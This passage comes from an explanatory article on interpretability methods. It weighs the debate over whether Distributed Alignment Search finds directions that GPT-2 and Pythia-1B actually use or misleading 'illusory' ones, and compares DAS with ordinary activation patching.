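Inside the MLP, removing the unreadable part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly helps the right answer. DAS had apparently activated a pathway that GPT-2 doesn't normally use. In the residual stream, all three patches work, which suggests that the model does use that direction. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is safer because everything the model computes at a token position passes through it. The study of the technician's pronoun also used the residual stream, so its result is probably less vulnerable to this problem.

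### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test can also reject a direction the network uses. In the toy network, only part of the $h_3$ direction is readable in the test's sense. When they patched along that part alone, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify $h_3$ as misleading.

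Their calculation depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, which makes the output 5, so $h_3$ passes. But the misleading direction passes too, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer, and patching along that direction always gives the source's answer. The example therefore shows how a misleading swap works, but it can't show whether the test is reliable.

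Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about GPT-2. The patch inside the MLP changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while their own work with DAS often reaches about 85%. They would call 4.2% a failure to find anything, not a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of criticism in their original paper. They point out that several components usually share a task, so one that removes nearly half of the logit difference is important even if it can't flip the answer alone.

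Researchers also disagree about what counts as misleading. Wu and colleagues consider it normal for distributed representations to have parts that later layers don't use, since nothing forces a model's activations to vary only in the directions those layers use. A researcher who wants to control the output may not mind which route the swap takes. But the route matters a great deal when looking for the layer where a model resolves a pronoun, so it makes sense to patch the whole activation as well and check that the effect remains.

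### DAS compared with ordinary patching

Mueller and colleagues published a benchmark of interpretability methods in 2025. According to Trinley and colleagues, DAS was the benchmark's best method for locating the variables a model uses.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026) are more critical in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. They studied sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of "liked" and the sentence can end there. If "that" replaces "who", the verb needs an object after it, such as "her". They trained DAS on some types of sentence and tested it on another, once with familiar vocabulary and once with new words and a new template.

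In Pythia-1B, ordinary activation patching found nearly the same pattern of layers in both tests. DAS did not generalise to the new words and template. Even on familiar vocabulary, it found weaker effects in the attention outputs of the early and middle layers, so a researcher using only DAS might have concluded that the later layers mattered more. DAS agreed better with ordinary patching when the researchers applied it to individual heads.

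Ordinary patching has nothing to train, so it can't overfit in this way. This comparison also used a weak version of DAS, with a single direction and only 100 training steps. More varied data would probably help. Makelov and colleagues also found that DAS can overfit when the training sentences contain only a few names.

The two results are compatible, because a method can be the best at finding a known variable in a benchmark and still learn the peculiarities of a small dataset. Trinley and colleagues' study of the technician's pronoun runs the same risk. They had far more training items, but both sides of their 80/20 training and test split were built from the same kind of templates, and they chose each model's best layer by its test score. Testing the learned rotations on occupations and sentence patterns absent from training would better show whether those layers hold the pronoun.
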